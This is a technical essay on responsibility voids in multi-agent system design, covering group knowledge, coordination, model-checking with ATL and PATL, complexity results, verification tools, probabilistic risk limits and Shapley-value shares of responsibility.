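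In practice, nothing changes if we add a monitor, M, who sees the formats but cannot act or send messages. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study an extreme case of this kind, in which one agent can act but knows nothing about the state, and the other sees the state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They prove that the two can never have common knowledge of the current state. Whether H and M still count as a coalition that could have stopped the corrupted data depends on how we define group knowledge.

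### What a group knows

Logicians use three notions of group knowledge:

- *Everyone knows* a fact if each member knows it.
- A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- A group has *pooled knowledge* of a fact if its members would know it after putting all their information together. The literature calls this distributed knowledge.

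Under each notion, a group's strategy must work from a different set of states. For pooled knowledge, these are the states that no member can rule out. If everyone must know, the set also includes every state that at least one member can't rule out. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses this condition. For common knowledge, the set also includes states reached through a chain, such as a state that one member thinks another might consider possible. Each set contains the previous one, so a group that knows how to prevent the harm under common knowledge also knows how under the other two notions.

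All three differ in the following example. Two operators who can't communicate each control a valve on a pipeline. To prevent a spill, both must close their valves at low or medium pressure and leave them open at high pressure. Operator 1's gauge shows only whether the pressure is high, and operator 2's shows only whether it is low.

| Pressure | What prevents the spill | Able with pooled knowledge | Able if everyone must know | Able if it must be common knowledge |
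|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | both close | yes | yes | no |
| Medium | both close | yes | no | no |
| High | both leave open | yes | no | no |

The two gauges together determine the pressure, so pooled knowledge is enough in every row. At medium pressure, operator 2 can't rule out high pressure and doesn't know whether to close. At low pressure, both know that closing is right, but operator 1 can't rule out medium pressure, at which operator 2 would be unsure, so operator 1 can't be certain that operator 2 will close. Because the spill is avoidable at every pressure, the coalition of both operators would pass automatically if they always knew the pressure, by the previous section's result for the coalition of all agents. With limited information, even that coalition can fail.

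Which notion of group knowledge fits depends on how the members can work together. Jamroga and Ågotnes connect pooled knowledge with robbers who can discuss their plans before acting, and common knowledge with robbers who must coordinate on the fly. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) gives the example of a panel of experts, which does best by combining what its members know. It adds that common knowledge may be essential when messages can get lost, and that people who meet and share everything turn their pooled knowledge into common knowledge. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) assumes that members share what they know before acting, so each member's action may depend on anything the group as a whole can distinguish. Gladyshev and colleagues consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame and common knowledge too strong to be applicable, so they require everyone to know.

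Assuming pooled knowledge, H and M can stop the corrupted data and release the rest, even though M cannot tell H anything. If M could report to H in time, the designer could model the report as one of M's actions. H would then know the formats after receiving the report, without any assumption about pooling. M could also be to blame for staying silent. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) defines a second-order kind of blame for a coalition that knew how another coalition could have prevented the harm and did not warn it.

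A group may be able to carry out a plan without every member knowing that it works. Duijf and Broersen (2016), in *Representing Strategies*, argue that it also matters how knowledge of the strategy is distributed among the members. W only has to know that he should drop his pill, and S only that he should not drop his. Jamroga and Ågotnes make a similar point about a company that hires consultants to work out a plan. The consultants must know that the plan will succeed, while the staff only need to be able to follow it. A designer can play the consultants' role by giving each agent its instructions. These may be enough to prevent the harm, but it is less clear that they justify blaming an agent who departed from them without knowing what they were for.

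### Two equally good plans

Even with common knowledge, A and B may fail to match their formats if they can't talk. Both know the initial state, and it is common knowledge that they succeed if both choose format 1 or both choose format 2, so the pair meets even the strictest of these conditions. Each knows that both plans work, but neither knows which one the other will follow.

*Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) defines one choice as at least as good as a second if it succeeds against every choice by the other players that the second succeeds against. For A, format 1 succeeds only if B chooses 1, and format 2 only if B chooses 2. Neither format is at least as good as the other, so A has no optimal choice, and neither does B. The friends who missed each other at Grand Central Station and Café Central were in the same position.

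W and S don't have this difficulty. Their only joint action that works in all four rows is for W to drop his pill and S to hold back, so if both want the king to live, each can work out his part without communicating. But W also belongs to the trio with N and E, whose plan requires him to hold back, so he has to know which group is acting before he knows what to do.

A and B need a convention, a rule such as "always use format 1" that both know and expect the other to follow. A designer can write one into the agents' instructions. Agents who face the same situation repeatedly may also learn one, as in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013), where they use the results of past rounds to estimate what the others did. A cautious designer would accept A and B as an eligible pair only if the model includes a convention or an opportunity to agree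 on one. A convention doesn't let either agent prevent the harm alone, since the other may still ignore it.

### Agents who could have found out

Suppose H can open the file and look at the formats before deciding. If the model includes looking as an action, H has a strategy of looking first, then releasing the data if the formats match and halting if they differ. This strategy is uniform because H can tell the two cases apart after looking, and H knows in advance that it works. So if H releases corrupted data without looking, there was an earlier state in which H knew how to prevent the harm without blocking good data. The stricter check still needs adjusting to protect only releases that follow a look, because no uniform rule can allow H to release good data unseen while preventing H from releasing corrupted data unseen.

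Sometimes an agent can learn how to prevent a harm only if another agent makes that possible. In an example from Baier and colleagues, the harm is that two coins show different sides. Player 1 chooses between two versions of the game. In the first, players 2 and 3 each choose a side without seeing the other's choice. In the second, one coin is tossed at random, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side for the other. Players 1 and 3 can prevent the harm together, because player 1 can pick the second version, in which player 3 will know which side to choose.

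Baier and colleagues assume that agents do not forget, but Yazdanpanah and colleagues use strategies without memory, so under their definition an agent who looked at the formats earlier can use that information only if its current state still reflects it. For a language model, it may be unclear what counts as knowing. The definitions agree that knowledge gained after the harm does not count, and *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* justifies this by arguing that nobody should be blamed for a harm they learned how to prevent only afterwards.

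If agents are responsible only for harm they knew how to prevent, they can avoid responsibility by not gathering information. Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses that can't be told apart without a test. One drug cures the first, another cures the second, and nothing cures the third. A doctor skips the test, gives no drug, and loses a patient who had the first illness. She could not rule out the incurable illness, so no strategy, even one that included the test, was sure to save the patient. Under this rule, she isn't responsible. She would have been responsible if she had run the test and then withheld the drug. Judging her by the patient's actual illness removes this excuse, but it also makes a doctor who has no test responsible for guessing the wrong drug.

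A designer can separate these cases by requiring the strategy to work only in the states that the agent considers possible and from which it could have prevented the harm. Neither Baier and colleagues nor Gladyshev and colleagues include this restriction in their definitions. Under it, the doctor who skipped the test is responsible, because testing and then giving the right drug works for both curable illnesses. If no test is available, no single strategy works for both, so a doctor who guesses the wrong drug is not responsible.

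## How the check is run and what it costs

If every agent always knows the current state, a program can run the check in two stages. It first labels, for each eligible coalition, the states in which that coalition has preventive ability. It then searches for a path that leads from the initial state to a harm without passing through any labelled state. Such a path is a void, and the program can print it step by step as a counterexample. If there is no such path, the design is void-free.

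To label the states for a coalition Γ, the program starts with all states that are not harms. It removes every state in which Γ has no joint action that keeps the system in the set whatever the other agents do. Removing a state can leave Γ without such an action in other states, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes. Γ has preventive ability in exactly the states that remain, because in each of them it can keep the system inside the set, which contains no harm. In a removed state, whatever Γ does, the other agents can respond with actions that take the system closer to a harm.

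The table shows which states get a label for each agent in the earlier data example, where the harm is corrupted data and H sees the formats before releasing the data or halting the run.

| State | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial state** | no | no | yes |
| **Formats match** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Formats differ** | no | no | yes |
| **Intact data, or no data** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Corrupted data** | no | no | no |

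For A, the program first removes the corrupted state. It then removes the states where the formats differ, because H may release the data, and finally the initial state, because B may pick the other format. For H, it removes only the corrupted state. If A and B are the only eligible agents, the path from the initial state through differing formats to corrupted data contains no labeled state, so the program reports a void. If H is also eligible, the initial state has a label and the design passes.

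The stricter check, which protects harmless runs, uses the same search with different labels. The program labels each state in which a coalition passes the test for selective ability described earlier.

### The check as one formula

A designer can also write the whole check as a formula of Alur and colleagues' logic and give it to an existing program. Let Γ₁, …, Γₘ be the eligible coalitions, and let N stand for the statement that none of them has preventive ability:

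N = ¬⟨⟨Γ₁⟩⟩ □ ¬harm ∧ … ∧ ¬⟨⟨Γₘ⟩⟩ □ ¬harm

The design is void-free if and only if the following formula is true in the initial state:

¬⟨⟨all⟩⟩ (N U harm)

U means "until", so N U harm is true of a play if a harm occurs at some moment and N is true at every moment before it. The operator ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ means only that such a play exists. It doesn't make the coalition of all agents eligible, which would make the check trivial. With the negation in front, the formula means that no such play exists.

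The definition of a void concerns the first harm on a path, whereas "until" also allows a later one. This makes no difference, because if N is true at every moment before a later harm, it is also true at every moment before the first. If the initial state is a harm, the formula is correctly false, since nobody had a chance to act.

Alur and colleagues showed that a program can check a formula of this kind in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues rely on the same bound in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (2021). N has one part for each eligible coalition, so the time the void check takes grows in proportion to the number of eligible coalitions.

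With 20 agents and a limit of three members, there are 1,350 eligible coalitions: 20 single agents, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Checking the groups of three is enough for the verdict, because adding members to a coalition never removes its ability to prevent the harm. In general, the program can skip any eligible coalition that is part of a larger eligible one. A designer who also wants to know whom to blame needs to check all 1,350, because a group is a candidate for blame only if no smaller group within it could have prevented the harm. The number of coalitions rises quickly with the size limit; 20 agents form 15,504 groups of five and 184,756 groups of ten.

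### How the design is written down

The number of steps in the check is proportional to the number of transitions, which can be very large. If 20 agents each choose between two actions at the same time, that one state has 1,048,576 possible combinations of actions. Examining them for all 1,140 groups of three agents takes about 1.2 billion steps.

If agents act one at a time, the designer can draw the design as a tree, with a node for every situation and a branch for every action. Shi labels the tree separately for each agent, working back from the endings. Every harmless ending gets a label. A node where the agent acts gets one if at least one branch leads to a labelled node, and a node where another agent acts gets one only if all branches do. In the Montana clemency case, the legislature first votes on a bill that would let the governor act without the board. Apart from the endings, the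 only labelled nodes are the two where the governor decides, and they are labelled only for the governor. The path on which the legislature rejects the bill and the board denies the petition passes through neither node, so it is a void.

Shi proves that this kind of computation takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the length of the formula. A tree for 20 agents who each choose once between two actions has about 2.1 million nodes, so labelling it for each individual agent takes about 42 million steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer. With 40 agents, the tree has about 2.2 trillion nodes.

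The same design may be very short in another notation. Suppose each of the 40 agents either signs a document or doesn't, and the harm is that nobody signs. A Boolean formula with 40 variables joined by "or" describes when the harm is avoided. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree can therefore be far too slow relative to the size of the formula. Jiang and Naumov measure complexity relative to the size of the formula. In their setting, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all earlier actions, and only single agents can be held responsible.

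### Reading the cost from the quantifiers

Let vᵢ be the action of agent i, and let γ be the formula that is true when there is no harm. The design is void-free if

∀v₁ … ∀vₙ ( ¬γ → there is an agent i with ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ )

The condition is that, for every harmful play, some agent i had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever actions followed, with the agents before i acting as they did in that play. It has three blocks of quantifiers: "for all" plays, "there is" an action, and "for all" later actions. The choice of agent i doesn't count as a block, because a program can try the n agents in turn.

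Π₃ is the class of problems that have this form, with three alternating blocks beginning with "for all". Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a design is void-free is Π₃-complete, which means it belongs to Π₃ and is as hard as any problem in the class. Their conclusion that no efficient procedure exists depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

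The hardness proof turns any statement of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z, φ" into a design with three agents. The first agent chooses x, the second chooses y and whether a switch t is on, and the third chooses z. The harm is avoided only if φ is true and t is on.

- If the statement is true, the second agent can always pick a suitable y and turn t on. The second agent is then responsible for every harm, so there is no void.
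- If the statement is false, the first agent can choose an x for which no y works. Suppose the second agent then leaves t off. The harm occurs, and the second agent could not have guaranteed safety after that x. Neither could the other two, since they don't control t, so this play is a void.

Checking the design for voids therefore determines whether the statement is true. The proof needs only three agents, so the check can be hard even with few agents. The difficulty can come entirely from the number of actions. For example, an agent who fills in a form with 30 yes-or-no boxes has more than a billion possible actions.

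Checking for diffusion of responsibility is easier. A design is free of it if, for every harmful play and every pair of agents, at least one of the two had no safe action, meaning that whatever it did, there were later actions that would have led to the harm. This condition has only two blocks of quantifiers, "for all" and "there is", and Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₂-complete.

Checking for both properties together is only Π₂-complete, which is easier than checking for voids alone. In a design with exactly one responsible agent for every harm, the first agent on a path who can guarantee safety is responsible for any harm that follows, so no later agent can be. The outcome must therefore be settled as soon as this agent has acted. If it were still open, some later agent would face the last choice that mattered, could choose safety or harm, and would be responsible after choosing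 harm.

The third block of quantifiers then disappears. Checking whether the first agent had a safe action normally means considering all later actions, but if the outcome no longer depends on them, finding one harmless continuation is enough. The outcome is settled when every pair of continuations gives the same result, which is a simple "for all" statement.

Allowing higher-order responsibility makes the check computationally harder. In their paper on the concept, Jiang and Naumov prove that the check with d levels is Π₂ₔ₊₁-complete.

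Jiang and Naumov also conclude that designers cannot rely on trying out designs and verifying them by brute force. This seems right for large designs, but completeness results describe how the hardest cases grow, and the tree for 20 agents with two actions each is small enough to check in full.

### When agents see only part of the state

The labelling procedure fails when agents have limited information, because it chooses an action separately for each state. For the rescuer at the safe, it would find the right code in each state and label every state, although no single code works in all of them. The program therefore has to consider whole strategies.

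There are finitely many strategies without memory, but an agent who can distinguish 30 situations and has two actions in each has more than a billion uniform ones. Testing one is quick, because the program only has to fix the agent's actions and look for a path to the harm. Deciding whether a coalition has preventive ability in a state is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly verify a yes answer given the right evidence, in this case the strategy. To check for voids, the program answers this question for each state and each eligible coalition, then searches for a path as before. This puts the void check in Δ₂, the class of problems a program could solve quickly if it could get the answer to any NP question in one step. Checking arbitrary formulas of Alur and colleagues' logic under these strategies is Δ₂-complete.

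If agents remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can correctly check every formula of the logic for every design. Alur and colleagues reported this in 2002, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) gives a formal proof. The proof encodes Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers, as games, so an algorithm that could check every formula could also decide whether any given machine runs forever, which no algorithm can do. Running forever means never reaching a halting state, so it has the same logical form as the property that a harm never occurs.

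Checking for voids is at least as hard as deciding whether a coalition can prevent a harm. Any game can be extended with a first step in which a member of a coalition Γ either causes the harm at once or starts the game. If Γ is the only eligible coalition, the new design is void-free exactly when Γ could have prevented the harm from the start of the original game. An algorithm that checks for voids would therefore also decide whether Γ has this ability.

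A designer can avoid undecidability by limiting the length of plays, because agents then have only finitely many strategies even with memory. The designer can also restrict who sees what. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that the problem is decidable for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. The two pipeline operators in the previous section don't meet this condition, since each gauge shows something the other doesn't. A single agent always meets it, and the program can then track the set of states the agent considers possible, but 30 states already give about a billion such sets. Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall*, call the verification of abilities with memory "notoriously hard" and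 say there have been very few attempts at it.

The check for perfect information is useful as a first step. Having less information never makes an agent better able to prevent an outcome, so every void this check finds is also a void when agents see only part of the state. However, a system that passes may still have voids when agents have limited information.

The same reasoning works with better estimates. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) develops lower and upper approximations for strategies without memory. The lower one labels only states in which the coalition has the ability, and the upper one labels all of those states and possibly some others. If a design passes with the lower labels, it is void-free. If it fails with the upper labels, the void is real. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

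### Tools

Several existing model checkers, which are programs that test whether a model satisfies a formula, could run most of the check. MCMAS is an open-source checker for multi-agent systems, and Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues cite it as evidence that Alur and colleagues' logic is practical to implement. ATL*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) handles a richer logic that includes the void formula. It represents sets of states symbolically, which made it significantly faster than a version that lists states one by one. It was tested on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario. It can also restrict a formula to finite plays, which was faster still and suits designs in which every run ends.

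PRISM-games is built for games with chance, but it can also check games without chance, which are a special case. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), it supports agents that take turns and agents that act at the same time, and it builds the whole game before checking it. It would therefore run into the growth in transitions described above. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) explains that checking a coalition's ability in PRISM-games essentially reduces to a game between two players, the coalition and everyone else. With 20 agents and groups of three, the void check would need to solve 1,140 of these two-player games on the same model. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) lists PRISM-games case studies from fields such as finance, computer security, robot navigation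 and power control.

Kurpiewski's checker STV implements the approximations for agents with limited information and no memory. He applied it to the card game bridge, drone teams, factories and electronic voting, and reports conclusive results on models with millions of states that exact methods could not handle. Even a small system can reach this size, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts produce about a million states. The model also needs care when agents act at their own pace. *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) shows that standard ways of modelling such agents can give counterintuitive results about what they are able to do.

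There seems to be no published tool that runs the whole void check, and no published case study of it on a real system. The closest is probably the program in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which reads non-probabilistic models in the PRISM format and calculates how much responsibility each state, or group of states, bears for a violation. It does not search for harmful paths on which no agent had preventive ability. To run the check today, a designer would have to write a program that lists the eligible coalitions and generates the formula for an existing checker.

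## Voids when harm is a matter of probability

So far, the check has tested whether a coalition could have ruled out the harm. Often nobody can, because some risk remains whatever the agents do. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of an agent that prescribes a treatment. Without treatment, the patient dies with a probability of 60%. Treatment A lowers this to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%.

No treatment brings the risk to zero, so the prescribing agent never has preventive ability and every death is a void. This holds whether the agent chose treatment C, the best available, or treatment A, which leaves the risk 45 percentage points higher. Making more coalitions eligible doesn't help, because even the coalition of all agents can't rule out a death by chance. Without chance, that coalition could prevent any avoidable harm, since nobody outside it could interfere.

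The yes-or-no test can also be too strict. In another example from the same paper, a self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident if it keeps its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it stops in a parking lot. Because stopping guarantees safety, a car that keeps its normal speed and has an accident is responsible under the test. A car that speeds up and has no accident is not responsible, although it ran the same risk as one that sped up and crashed.

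### Three tests for a risk

Gladyshev and colleagues therefore hold agents responsible for the risk they create, whether or not harm follows. The law does something similar with reckless driving, or with leaving a firearm where a child can reach it. They propose two tests:

- *Safest option:* a group is responsible if the risk is higher than a level it could have guaranteed.
- *Increased risk:* a group is responsible if the risk has risen and the group could have kept it from rising.

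Both keep the conditions on knowledge and smaller groups from their definition for harms that have occurred. Without those conditions, the formulas are

Safest option: ∃r ( Pr(harm) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃δ [δ] Pr(harm) < r )

Increased risk: ∃r ( Pr(harm) > r ∧ Y ( Pr(harm) = r ∧ ∃δ [δ] Pr(harm) ≤ r ) )

Here r is a level of risk from a finite list. As before, Y means "in the previous state" and [δ] means "after the joint action δ".

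Under the safest-option test, the prescribing agent is responsible if it chooses A or B, even if the patient survives. This seems right, but the same test gives an odd result for the car, which is responsible for keeping its normal speed because it could have stopped. The increased-risk test suits the car example better, because the car is responsible only if it speeds up. But this test gives an odd result for the prescribing agent, which is never responsible because even treatment A lowers the risk from its starting level of 60%.

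Gladyshev and colleagues also describe a version of the safest-option test with a tolerance, which lets agents exceed the lowest possible risk by a set amount. With a tolerance of 0.001 percentage points, the car may keep its speed but not increase it, and the prescribing agent must still choose C. This tolerance works for both examples only because it happens to match the car's normal risk.

Under a third test, from earlier work by the same researchers, a group is responsible if the risk exceeds a fixed limit and the group could have kept it at or below that limit. A car that speeds up is responsible if the limit is 0.001% but not if it is 0.005%.

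### Voids relative to a limit

The fixed-limit test leads to a definition of a void based on excessive risk instead of harm. For a chosen limit α, a state in which the agents have made their choices and only chance remains is a *quantitative void* if its risk exceeds α and no eligible coalition had, in any earlier state, a strategy that would have kept the risk at or below α whatever the others did. If chance plays no part and agents don't randomise, the risk is always 0 or 100%, so any limit below 100% gives the same voids as the ordinary check.

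The table shows the result for the prescribing agent under three limits.

| Limit | Treatment A (55%) | Treatment B (30%) | Treatment C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | responsible | within the limit | within the limit |
| **20%** | responsible | responsible | within the limit |
| **5%** | void | void | void |

At 5%, even the best treatment produces a void, because nobody can meet the limit. A void can also arise because the design splits the power to meet the limit among too many agents. A designer can tell these cases apart by testing the coalition of all agents. If even that coalition can't meet the limit, no reallocation of decisions will help. At 5% the check also gives the same result for A and C, so the safest-option test is still useful alongside it.

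### One hundred small risks

Suppose 100 software agents share a server, and each decides whether to run a script that has an independent 1% chance of deleting a database. If all of them run it, the risk of deletion is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. If one agent abstains, the risk falls only to 63.0%.

If k agents abstain and the rest run the script, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. A coalition of k agents can guarantee this level and no lower, because all the others may run the script. With 31 abstaining, the risk is 50.02%, so at least 32 must abstain to bring the risk to 50% or less.

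| Limit | Smallest coalition that can keep to it |
|---|---|
| **64%** | none needed |
| **63.1%** | 1 agent |
| **60%** | 9 agents |
| **50%** | 32 agents |
| **25%** | 72 agents |
| **10%** | 90 agents |
| **1%** | 99 agents |
| **0%** | 100 agents |

If coalitions of up to ten agents are eligible, the design passes with a limit of 60%. With a limit of 50% it fails, and every play in which at least 69 agents run the script is a void. A small change in the limit can also change the result. If all 100 agents run the script, each is individually responsible under a limit of 63.1%, because it could have lowered the risk to 63.03% by abstaining. Under a limit of 63%, none is individually responsible, because 63.03% is still above the limit.

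A program that tests coalitions one by one would also have too many to check, since 100 agents can form about 1.4 × 10²⁶ coalitions of 32. Testing one coalition of each size is enough in this example because all the agents are alike, but a real system would rarely be so uniform.

The tests that need no limit disagree about this design. Under the increased-risk test, only all 100 agents together are responsible, because the risk starts at zero and no smaller group can keep it there. Under the safest-option test, each agent is responsible if all of them run the script. But if one agent abstains, the risk is 63.0% and the other 99 are no longer individually responsible. None of them could have guaranteed a lower risk by abstaining, because the agent that did abstain might have run the script. It is hard to defend letting one agent's restraint excuse the rest. This happens because, under this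 test, an agent's ability is measured against the worst that the others might have done, even when they did something better.

### Stochastic games and PATL

To run such a check on a design with several steps, the designer needs a model that includes chance, usually a concurrent stochastic game. This is a concurrent game structure in which the agents' combined actions determine a probability for each possible next state, instead of a single next state. A strategy may also be randomised, giving a probability for each action in each state. Once every agent has a strategy, the game becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and the probability of harm is a single number.

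Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic, or PATL, extends Alur and colleagues' logic to these games. The formula

⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ P≤α [ ◇≤k harm ]

means that the coalition Γ has a strategy with which the probability of harm within k steps is at most α, whatever the others do. This is the probabilistic counterpart of preventive ability. If the formula is false for every eligible coalition in every state up to the point where the risk exceeds α, there is a quantitative void.

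*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the example of two cars approaching a junction in the snow. They crash if neither stops. When they brake, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails 60% of the time. The table gives the probability of a crash.

| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
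| **Car 1 brakes** | 12% | 20% |
| **Car 1 doesn't brake** | 60% | 100% |

By braking, car 1 can guarantee a risk of at most 20% and car 2 a risk of at most 60%. Together they can guarantee a risk of at most 12%. Suppose neither brakes. With a risk limit of 30%, car 1 alone is responsible. With a limit of 15%, only the pair is responsible, so there is a void if only single agents are eligible. With a limit of 10%, there is a void whichever coalitions are eligible.

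Randomised strategies can change whether there is a responsibility void, even in a game without chance. In the earlier data example, A and B corrupt the data if they choose different formats. If either agent chooses by tossing a coin, the formats differ with probability 50% whatever the other does. If the limit on the probability of corruption is 50%, each agent can therefore keep to it alone. If they choose different formats without tossing a coin, each is responsible for not having tossed one, which is a strange reason to blame an agent.

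In a game with several steps, the designer must also decide when to measure the risk. A strategy whose risk of harm is 1% at the start may lead, one time in a hundred, to a state where harm is certain. If the risk is measured again in that state, the coalition has exceeded the limit it met at the start.

Gladyshev and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties with a different model. It assigns probabilities to states, to describe how the last step could have turned out, whereas a stochastic game assigns them to actions, to describe what will happen next. Each state in their model has only one predecessor, so an investigator always knows which choice led to it. In a stochastic game, several histories may end in the same state. A designer can convert a stochastic game into this form by unfolding it to a fixed depth. Checking a formula then takes time polynomial in the size of the unfolded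 model and the length of the formula, but the unfolded model may be much larger than the game.

### Shares of responsibility

The tests above give a yes or no for each coalition. Mu and Najib instead use the Shapley value to measure how much responsibility each agent has. An agent's share is the average change in the group's result when that agent joins, taken over every possible order of adding the agents one at a time.

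The shares depend on the value assigned to each group. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) uses a model without chance and gives a group the value 1 if it can enforce safety and 0 if it cannot. Mu and Najib use the probability of harm when the group's members act as they actually did and everyone else does their best to avoid the harm.

Suppose neither car brakes. The group of both cars then has the value 100%. Car 1 alone has the value 60%, the risk if only car 2 brakes, and car 2 alone has the value 20%, the risk if only car 1 brakes. The empty group has the value 12%, the risk that remains if both brake. If car 1 joins first, it adds 48 points and car 2 adds 40. If car 2 joins first, it adds 8 points and car 1 adds 80. The average is 64 points for car 1 and 24 for car 2. Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes are better, so its failure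 to brake raises the risk more.

The shares add up to 88 points, the difference between the actual risk of 100% and the unavoidable 12%. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the part of the risk that the agents could have avoided by acting together. They count this as a merit because it leaves no responsibility unassigned. It is also a limitation for a designer looking for voids. Some agent has a share whenever all the agents together could have done better, so the shares cannot reveal a void, and neither can a check in which the coalition of all agents is eligible.

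In the server example, the agents are interchangeable, so if all of them run the script, they have equal shares of 0.63 points each. This is more than the 0.37 points by which any one agent could have lowered the risk when the others all ran it, and less than the one point that a script adds when nobody else runs one.

### Responsibility as a term in the logic

Mu and Najib add these shares to PATL, so that a formula can state, for example, that no car's share of responsibility for a crash exceeds a given number under given strategies. They call the result PATL-SR. It follows an earlier extension, PATL+R, from Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses two other notions:

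- *Active* responsibility is close to seeing to an outcome, as described earlier.
- *Passive* responsibility is close to the causal responsibility of Baier, Funke and Majumdar: the agent could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while the others did what they did.

Passive responsibility requires less than preventive ability, because the agent's alternative only has to work against what the others actually did. The two friends who missed each other are both passively responsible, since each could have gone to where the other was waiting. A check based on passive responsibility would find far fewer voids, but it could count an agent as responsible even if the agent had no way of knowing what to do.

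PATL+R also gives each notion a degree. In the paper's example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or hold back. If both try, they collide, and if neither does, the ball drops. Suppose each agent is equally likely to try or hold back, and they collide. Three equally likely combinations of choices would have avoided the collision. An agent could have brought about one of them by changing only its own choice, so its degree of passive responsibility is one third.

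Both papers then define an agent's utility as its reward minus a penalty that grows with its responsibility. The program searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For the ball game, Mu and colleagues find an equilibrium in which one agent catches and the other holds back.

The car example shows why a designer might want to compute this. Suppose that not braking saves each car time worth 1 unit, that the cars lose nothing directly in a crash, and that the penalty is λ times a car's share. If λ is 5, car 1 always brakes, because its penalty for not braking would be at least 2.4 units. When car 1 brakes, car 2's share for not braking is only 8 points, a penalty of 0.4 units, so it doesn't brake. The crash risk is then 20%, although it would be 12% if both cars braked. Car 2 brakes only if λ is above 12.5. So a penalty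 that is fair in the sense of matching each agent's influence can leave the less capable agent with little reason to be careful.

Both papers prove that checking formulas of the extended logics and computing such equilibria can be done in PSPACE, meaning with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Mu and Najib note that the same bound holds for the logic without responsibility terms. But the bound limits memory, not time. Their procedure for one agent's share goes through every group of the other agents, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ groups when there are 100 agents.

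Neither paper reports experiments. The ball game has two agents and four states, and the junction has two agents and three. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann did test a prototype, but on models without chance.

### Who sets the limit

Gladyshev and colleagues consider the fixed-limit test too narrow because legal doctrines and endangerment offences usually don't include a probability threshold separating responsible from irresponsible conduct. They leave the choice of test to the modeller. They also think a few levels of risk are often enough, such as low, medium and high, or categories like the "fewer than 1 in 1000" used for the side effects of medicines.

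A check for quantitative voids needs a numerical limit, which has the same weakness as the list of eligible coalitions. Raising the limit can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so a designer who sets it after seeing the results can get any design to pass. It would be better for a regulator, or the people exposed to the harm, to set the limit before the designer runs the check. Otherwise, the designer can publish the smallest coalition for each limit, as in the table for the 100 agents, and let others decide what is acceptable. Either way, the result depends on the probabilities in the model, which are especially hard to estimate for learned agents.

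The limit must also apply to the whole system. If each of the 100 agents comes from a different supplier, who checks it separately against a limit of 1%, all of them pass, although together they create a risk of 63.4%. Risk also accumulates when one system runs many times. If the car's risk of an accident is 0.001% on a single trip, the chance of at least one accident in 100,000 trips is about 63%.

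### Void or shared responsibility

Suppose that all 100 agents run the script and the database is lost. Arguably this isn't a void, because every agent added to the risk and could have chosen not to. Each agent meets the avoidance condition in Braham and van Hees's criterion, which requires only a reasonable way to avoid contributing. The Shapley value supports this view by giving each agent a small, equal share. If each agent's penalty is its share multiplied by the cost of the loss, the penalties add up to the expected cost.

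This is arguably a void because nobody was in a position to keep the system safe. An agent that abstained would have lowered the risk by only 0.37 percentage points, and 63 agents would have had to abstain to halve it. Unless the design gives that many agents a way to coordinate, it is hard to see whom an operator could have relied on.

Shares are useful after a loss, when someone has to divide it. Before deployment, a designer needs to know who could keep the risk down, so many small contributions should count as a void whenever no eligible coalition can keep to the limit. The shares of the 100 agents add up to the same total as the share of a single agent whose one script has a 63.4% chance of deleting the database. But the single agent can remove the risk alone, while removing it in the other design takes all 100.

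## Accountability in teams that were given a task

The checks so far look for anyone who could have prevented a harm, whether or not preventing it was their job. In an organisation, people are usually held accountable for the tasks they were given. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' 2021 paper on teams therefore calls a team accountable if it was given a task and could have delivered it, but failed to.

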